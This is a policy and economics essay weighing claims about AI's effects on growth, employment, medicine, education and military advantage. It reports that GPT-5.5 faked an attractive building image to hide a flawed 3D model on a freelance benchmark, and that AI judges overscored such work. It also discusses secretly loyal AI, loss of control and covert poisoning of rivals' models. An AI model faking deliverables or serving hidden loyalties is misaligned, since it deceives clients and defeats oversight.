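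In these figures, the displaced workers stay idle. If all the people and machines in the automated half of the economy could move to the other half and work there just as well, output would quadruple instead of doubling. Many could not, at least not quickly, so the actual increase would probably fall between the two. Either way, the gain happens once. A doubling spread over twenty years adds about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward.

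Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence is striking if their measurements are right. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not surge. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, later productivity growth would have been 87% lower. But however many tasks firms automated, the economy still depended on the ones that remained. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated and when. When they assumed automation had happened half as fast, some of their results weakened considerably.

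They then used the model to project future growth. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster case starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate.

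Jones expects AI to be perhaps the most transformative technology of the modern era but still thinks its effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its harms. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, whereas an attacker with a superhuman hacking system needs to break only one.

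### If AI can do nearly everything

The same formula also supports the optimists' reply. If AI frees up 50% of tasks, output doubles. At 90% output is ten times as large, at 95% twenty times, and at 99% a hundred times. Because nearly all the gain comes from the last tasks to be freed up, someone who expects AI to do most tasks and someone who expects it to do practically all of them will forecast very different growth, even though their views may sound similar.

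Growth could therefore be explosive for a while even if some tasks always need a person. A twentyfold increase over ten years is growth of 35% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, the increase is only about 3.6-fold, or 14% a year. After that, growth would fall back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at about 0.5% a year.

Their examples of stubborn tasks include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping someone with dementia through a confused night. Most require manual skill, trust or both. Manual skill still seems to be an obstacle, since the robot that steered perfectly round a simulated warehouse in November got no laundry into the machine. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that Jones underestimates how general AI will be, and expects automation to reach the slow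 tasks much sooner, with growth of at least 30% by 2040.

Coey (2026) makes a more technical criticism in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. But real companies direct their research to where they can earn the most, and as other tasks become cheap, that is increasingly in the bottlenecks. Coey also objects that the model has no digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and that Jones and Tonetti fitted it to decades when nothing like current AI existed. He admits that listing improvements is far easier than building a model that includes them.

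Davidson and colleagues have built part of one. They report that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is true, but it leaves open what "fast enough" means for work such as teaching kindergarten. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most other obstacles, though they think governments could hold growth down for long only if they kept cooperating despite strong reasons to defect. They also object, fairly, that people who cite energy or land as limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

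A finance ministry can treat progress in software alone as weak evidence of explosive growth. Cheap robots that work unsupervised in ordinary homes and on building sites would be much stronger evidence.

### Productivity so far

American output per hour of work rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%. But a single quarter is weak evidence, since the bureau raised its figure for the previous quarter from 1.4% to 2.1% at the same time, as The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. That improvement is real, but the period begins three years before ChatGPT came out.

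Li (2026) breaks down recent productivity growth in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Output per hour in American business grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2004. About 1.3 points of the recent 2.5% came from firms giving workers more equipment and using what they had more intensively. Total factor productivity, which should reflect better technology, grew by 0.7% a year, barely above the 0.5% of 2005 to 2022 and far below the 2% of the internet boom.

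If AI caused the whole 0.2-point increase, its effect would be about three times Acemoglu's estimate and less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Li's comparison of industries gives little reason to credit AI with all of it. Professional services, finance, information and education use AI the most, but only professional services increased its contribution to productivity growth more than other industries did.

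These numbers are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed productivity, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s. In the models that predict explosive growth, it begins only once AI replaces people across most of the economy, so economic statistics could be quite ordinary a few years before that point. AI may also be contributing to growth in a way that Li's total factor productivity excludes, since data centres count as equipment.

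### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, the respondents were 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

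The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. This is above the usual government and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, but it would not transform the economy. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a skilled person five days. Most economists still expected growth to stay close to its recent pace, citing slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, possible shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies.

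Karger and colleagues also asked the economists to forecast growth in the rapid scenario, where by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. In this scenario, autonomous AI researchers compress years of work into months or days, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Their median forecast for 2050 was still only 3.5% growth, similar to growth in the decades after the Second World War.

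Someone persuaded by Erdil and Besiroglu will find that answer baffling, because their model depends on AI workers being as cheap and capable as people. But the scenario is a little weaker than it sounds. If AI can do only "most" tasks, the remaining ones could still limit growth, and a robot that assists in a factory may still need a human worker to assist. The economists were also much less sure about this scenario, and their forecasts varied widely.

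Perhaps the survey's most useful finding is that respondents disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differed on how fast AI would improve. They answered before most of 2026's advances, so they might now give rapid progress a higher probability, but impressive new models would not settle the main dispute about economic effects.

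Korinek and Jones, economists from different sides of the debate, have since worked together. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a September paper they wrote with colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, but even this allows for a larger effect than the American government's budget forecasters expect.

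### Official projections and political promises

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes the forecasts that Congress uses to judge taxes and spending. In its February outlook, CBO (2026) says wider use of generative AI will contribute to faster productivity growth, partly offsetting the slow growth of an ageing workforce. AI's expected effect is small. *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026) reports that CBO expects AI to make output 1% higher in 2036 than it would otherwise be, adding about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year. CBO projects that overall growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036 in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). It lists AI among the main uncertainties in its forecast.

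Other institutions' forecasts range more widely. Karger and colleagues cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, which expects AI to raise output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. They also cite the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose economists forecast that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Britain has set up an AI Economics Institute under the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson to build its own scenarios, and more than thirty firms have agreed to give it workplace data, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

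The table lists the main estimates in rough order of size. The first six give what AI adds to growth, and the last three give total growth.

| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Addition to US productivity growth, long run | Under 0.04 points a year |
| Acemoglu | Addition to US total factor productivity growth, ten years | About 0.07 points a year |
| CBO | Addition to US output growth, to 2036 | About 0.1 points a year |
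| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | Addition to output growth by 2030 | Under 0.5 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Addition to total factor productivity growth, ten years | 0.7 points a year |
| OECD | Addition to labour productivity growth, ten years, highly exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | Total US growth in 2050 | 3.5% |
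| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computers | Total US growth in 2040 | Nearly 10% |
| Bayesian Investor | Total growth by 2040 | At least 30% |

American political leaders predict faster growth than their official forecasters do, but far less than explosive growth. Early in 2026, Trump administration officials predicted growth of 3% to 4% for the year and suggested that the first quarter might top 6%, citing investment in factories and AI data centres, according to Lawder and Cowan of Reuters. The economy grew 2.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, according to Li's figures. A strong third quarter may have narrowed the gap between the officials' prediction and actual growth.

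The White House's Council of Economic Advisers has compared AI investment to the building of the railways. Bove reports that the council credited such investment with 1.3% of growth in 2025, presumably meaning 1.3 percentage points. Both this and CBO's tiny figure can be true, because the council counts what companies spend on building AI, while CBO estimates what the economy gains from using it. Spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If technology companies spent the same $650 billion on AI infrastructure every year, its direct contribution to growth would soon be zero, and any further gain would have to come from using the data centres.

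The gap matters most for the public debt. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* contrasts CBO's 1.8% growth with the 3.0% the administration expects. Over ten years, the faster rate would make the economy about 12% larger, twelve times the boost CBO expects from AI. CBO projects federal debt of 120% of annual output in 2036. In the larger economy, the same debt would be about 107% of output, before counting any extra tax revenue. A government that budgets for the higher rate can justify tax cuts or spending that look unaffordable at the lower one, and will have to borrow more if the growth doesn't come.

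Central banks face a similar bet. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, has argued that productivity gains from AI leave room for lower interest rates, since an economy that can produce more should have less inflation. But building data centres raises demand for workers, power and equipment straight away, while the extra output may take years to arrive. With inflation at 3.7% in July 2026, the Fed under Warsh kept its main rate between 3.5% and 3.75%. Li reports that investors then expected the rate to rise to about 4.25% by mid-2027.

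## Claims about jobs, incomes and daily life

An economy could grow quickly while many of its people lose their jobs. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the budget is balanced and a fifth of people are out of work. Elon Musk expects machines to produce so much that everyone can have a high income. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market.

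Statements about AI and jobs often merge three claims: that AI can do the tasks in a job, that employers will replace the worker, and that total employment will fall. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators and AI can do 90% of their work, so each translator can handle ten times as many documents. If lower prices bring in ten times as many orders, the agency still needs all 100 translators. If orders only triple, it needs 30, and total employment falls only if the other 70 can't find work elsewhere.

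### Amodei's warning and the economists' reply

Axios reported on 28 May 2025 that, according to Amodei, AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios paraphrased these figures rather than quoting him directly, and Amodei gave no probability. The five-year period ends in May 2030. American unemployment reached 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and again during the pandemic, but it has not reached 20% since the 1930s.

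Amodei's emphasis has since shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% may expand to fill people's time, as it does for the translators when orders rise tenfold. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The May and June statements are compatible if AI eventually learns to do the remaining 10% too.

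Many economists reply that technology also creates work. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI might be different. The electronic calculator put human calculators out of work, but it could not do the jobs they moved to. An AI system with general cognitive skills might learn those jobs too. The disagreement is therefore partly about how general AI will become, and past employment figures cannot settle that question.

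### Can AI do the work?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole pieces of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

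An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether it passes. To pass, it must meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version and be acceptable to a reasonable client. The headline score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

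In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached about 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 18% of the agents' early work and missing parts in 36%, so part of the improvement may come from agents now handing in complete, working files.

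The Center for AI Safety says the top score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news report, points out that a percentage cannot keep doubling. A score of 41.3% on these projects also does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those activities take up much of an employee's week.

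Clients might still try AI first on many projects, even though it usually fails. The evaluators took only 11 minutes on average to judge a result, and a client who could check as quickly would have about a four-in-ten chance of saving the freelancer's 11.5 hours on the median project. But the evaluators had a professional's finished version for comparison, and a real client would not. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model remained flawed. Using AI to check the work would not have solved this, since AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score.

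### Are employers replacing workers?

American unemployment was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but 178,000 people left the labour force, and people count as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Retirements and immigration restrictions have also reduced the number of people competing for jobs. A low rate is good evidence against mass unemployment so far, but it could hide weaker hiring.

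*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports weaker hiring, based on payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared.

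Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* reports that Brynjolfsson told the Washington Post he worries about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp" for people starting their careers.

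A year earlier, the gap was 15% on the same measure. If it kept widening by about four percentage points a year, it would reach roughly 35% by May 2030. That would be a serious loss of opportunity, but it would be less than Amodei's figure of one half, even if AI caused the whole gap.

AI may well not have caused all of the gap. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The researchers present their results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of AI's effect.

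In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

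Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant instead is missing from the payroll figures for exposed occupations but counts as employed in the household survey. The loss may appear years later in the graduate's earnings and career. The household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

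Workers' accounts suggest that few have lost jobs to AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 Americans by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI. The survey cannot count jobs that employers never advertised, because people cannot report losing them.

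New demand often helps different people from those who lose work. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a translator cannot easily become a machine learning programmer.

A review published by Brookings, an American policy research organisation, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The review seems right that the cause of the decline in hiring is uncertain, but it may be too cautious about the decline itself, which McCrory also sees among young people in jobs exposed to AI. But he finds no relative rise in unemployment in the occupations where people use Claude most to automate tasks, and in July he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a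 year.

### The automation scare of 1964–66

A similar argument reached President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964, when a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent him a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Besides revolutions in weapons and human rights, it described "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which the group expected to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Because most families depended on wages, the group wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

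The fear had some basis, because unemployment had averaged above 5% every year since 1958. In August 1964 Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., union leader Walter Reuther and economist Robert Solow.

In its 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission agreed that productivity had grown faster since the Second World War, but it blamed high unemployment mainly on weak demand rather than automation. If output per worker grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, spending has to grow by about 4.5% after inflation to keep everyone employed. If spending grows more slowly, unemployment rises even when technology advances at its usual pace. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It still expected some workers to need help, and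 recommended half a million public service jobs, two more years of free education and serious consideration of a guaranteed minimum income.

By the time the report appeared, unemployment had fallen to about 4%, helped by a large tax cut in 1964 and spending on the Vietnam War. It averaged 3.5% in 1969, when American employers had about 12 million more people on their payrolls than in 1964. Congress never adopted the job guarantee. President Richard Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House of Representatives in 1970, but the Senate never passed it.

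The commission was right about total employment, and its reasoning is still a good guide when a new technology arrives in a weak economy. But extra spending creates jobs only if employers need people to meet the extra demand. In the 1960s employers did, because no computer could draft a contract or answer a customer's complaint. If AI could do most new work more cheaply than people, much of the extra spending would go to AI services.

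### Universal high income

At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk said the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" in which "we have universal high income", the Financial Express reported. Gulf News' *Elon Musk* distinguishes this from universal basic income, a regular payment that covers basic needs, because Musk expects AI and robots to give everyone a much higher standard of living. He has used the phrase "universal high income" since at least 2023. In an April 2026 post, he proposed that the federal government send out cheques, arguing that there would be no inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods much faster than the supply of money. The Greek news report *Έλον Μασκ*, from enikos.gr, reproduces the post.

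The argument about inflation holds only if the extra goods are available by the time the payments begin. Paying $60,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $16 trillion, around half of current US output. If output were ten times as large, the same payments would take about 5% of it. Output would take nine years to grow that much at 30% a year, and 67 years at the 3.5% that economists expect even with rapid AI progress.

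Abundance also does not determine who gets the income. If a few companies own the AI and people's labour loses its value, payments to the public would depend on taxing those companies or sharing their ownership. Amodei has proposed versions of both, according to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report on his June essay.

### Medicine and education

Musk also said that robots and superintelligence could give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone in the room had, including him. The strongest trial evidence is for something much narrower, breast cancer screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) that screening with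 AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. AI improved care and saved scarce labour, but radiologists stayed in charge, and the trial has not shown whether fewer women die.

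In education, the usual promise is a personal tutor for every child, which Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in *The Intelligence Age*. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of lessons with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and is more than pupils there typically make in a year. However, teachers led the sessions, so the trial does not show that a child alone with a chatbot would do as well. Nor does it show that AI tutors would narrow the gaps between pupils, since the stronger pupils gained most.

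## Claims about military power and national advantage

On 29 September 2026, the day he renamed AI, President Trump said at the White House, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He expected a winner, a loser and probably no second place, according to the Indian news agency IANS. Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports that he had made the same claim at the United Nations a week earlier, using "AI" and "SI" interchangeably. Researchers who argue the point in detail make the narrower claim that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could gain a military and economic advantage that no other state could reverse.

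For that to happen, a lead in AI has to become a lead in weapons, cyber operations or economic growth. The lead also has to last long enough for the state to use it, and rivals must fail to copy, steal or sabotage the AI in the meantime.

### The Gulf War analogy and the Manhattan Project proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known case that superintelligence would bring military advantage in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft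 and better tank sights, a technological lead that Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

If a century of progress took ten years, each year would bring a decade of progress, so a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq. A six-month lead would be worth only five years. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be decisive, but only in a rapid takeoff, where months could separate human-level AI from AI that can shut down a rival's forces by hacking. At the pace METR measured in November, a six-month lead would give a country a useful advantage, but a far smaller one than the coalition had. If the leader's AI had a time horizon of 27 hours, its rival's would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours.

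The national security publication Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected governments to tighten security around AI, but the US government has since loosened some controls on chip exports.

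The idea of a race reached Congress on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on China, voted to approve the report. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and have the defence secretary give AI supplies the highest priority rating in government procurement. Its definition of AGI begins with AI that is as good as people in all cognitive domains but ends with AI that surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

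Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios in February 2025 that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". The commission's chapter on *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* argues that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power, and finds that the United States already led in AI models and total computing power. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

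### Turning better AI into military power

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), a study for RAND Europe, examines how AGI could shift power between states. A country that automated most of its labour might outgrow its rivals and could decide which other countries got access to its systems and on what terms. Its armed forces might analyse information faster, field large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons, and hide their real movements among decoys.

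Economic growth is a slow route to dominance, because even explosive growth would need most of a decade to produce an overwhelming advantage. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the faster one will be 1.6 times as large after two years and ten times as large after ten. If the leader grew by only 3.5% a year, the rate economists expect for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and its rival by 2%, the leader would be just 16% larger after ten years.

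New weapons could matter sooner, but Negele and colleagues caution that inventions have rarely changed the military balance suddenly. They list the tank, stealth technology, the machine that helped break Germany's Enigma code and early reconnaissance satellites as possible exceptions. They also cite critics of the Gulf War analogy, who attribute part of Iraq's defeat to poor training, bad command, low morale and international isolation.

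Another problem with the analogy is that the coalition had already bought its weapons and trained people to use them by 1991, whereas a superintelligence would at first have only designs. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes into equipment that troops can use. If a state leads by two years but needs five to field a new weapon, its rival will have comparable AI three years before the weapon arrives. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would multiply quickly and produce billions of drones. He may be right eventually, but those factories would have to exist before they could shorten the delay, and he acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow everything down.

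This objection mostly doesn't apply to cyber operations, because software doesn't need a factory. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as one possible "superweapon". (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.) The paper distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries in many conflicts but still leave it fearing their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove that fear too.

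A strategic monopoly is much harder to achieve. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage them, and that missile defences could stop whatever was left. But if a rival had 300 warheads and the attack disabled 99% of them, three would remain, enough to destroy three cities. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation against the real arsenal, so its leaders would have to risk those cities on their AI's prediction that it would work. A large lead in AI therefore seems more likely to let a country win a confrontation below the nuclear threshold than to let it dictate terms to every other country.

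The winner of a race to AGI might not be a state. Negele and colleagues describe how AGI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or let a few officials or company heads seize power with AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. Being first gives no one an advantage if nobody can control the AI.

### How long would a lead last?

Aschenbrenner is among those who think China might not stay behind for long. He argued in 2024 that it could make adequate AI chips with older manufacturing methods, and that in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal American algorithms, or even a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are enough to run a copy. He meant this as a case for locking down the laboratories. If they are not locked down, his argument implies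 that a second country may have superintelligence soon after the first builds it.

Anyone who stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, they could run only about a tenth as many copies. That might be enough to find a flaw in a rival's military network, but it would be a serious handicap in automating an economy. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect national power to depend on the number of chips a country has as well as the quality of its AI.

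Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about three points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. Companies may have much stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a small lead could grow within months, despite the earlier narrowing.

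It is also unclear what a country would have to do to win. Two legal scholars object in Lawfare that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, so they would probably call the question mistaken. Analysts at RAND think a country that isn't the first to develop advanced AI could pull ahead later if it copes better with accidents and disruption.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they take the possibility of a strategic monopoly seriously. They argue that satellites would spot the site and that many of the best researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. China would expect to end up at America's mercy, or to suffer the consequences if the Americans lost control of their AI. China would therefore have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to attack a Chinese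 project.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with espionage, then covertly corrupt a rival's training data or model weights so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with malware, and as a last resort fire missiles at the building. Burying the data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers might still get in. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that states don't attack centres that only run chatbots.

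In their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that this would work. Other critics, whom Negele and colleagues cite, argue that disabling a rival's project would be extremely difficult, and that states might need years, and perhaps some near-catastrophes, before they accepted being vulnerable to each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

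In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* reports that they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and answers that such threats are self-defence against a bid for dominance. The article also points out that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. This is a good reason to expect attempts at sabotage, but it does not show that they would succeed in time or that the victim would not retaliate. Covert sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent, because a state that mistakes an attack for a software bug will restart the training run.

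If the critics are right that sabotage would fail, one obstacle to a lasting advantage disappears, and racing looks more attractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why fear of disaster might not stop the race. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from striking first only if victory is worth more than

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

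where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of the strike. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. With a 90% chance of success, victory has to be worth about 122. With a 50% chance, it has to be worth 1,020. More destructive retaliation makes a first strike less attractive, so each side has good reason to wait.

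In the model's AGI race, a state that waits is in as much danger as one that races, because its rival may build the uncontrollable AI instead. *D* counts equally against racing and waiting, so it cancels out, and even the prospect of extinction gives neither state a reason to hold back. This result depends on the assumption that one state's restraint has no effect on the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) considers a wider range of cases. In some, both states fear catastrophe enough to pause. In others, both would prefer a joint pause, but each worries that the other will cheat, so they need a way to coordinate. They race regardless only if each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe.

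Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders will be so afraid of falling behind that they will accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Some analysts would rather make countries less afraid of coming second in AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making America's AI systems and infrastructure resilient enough to withstand attacks, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add mutual restraint and assurances. A country can start building resilience without its rival's consent, but resilience would offer little protection against the kind of AI that Aschenbrenner describes.

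### What security practitioners expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners, mostly current or former American officials, for the Institute for Security and Technology. When asked where AI offered the armed forces the most, 73% chose cyber defence and 61% chose intelligence analysis. In both areas, AI would improve work that armed forces already do, a much less dramatic change than disarming a nuclear power.

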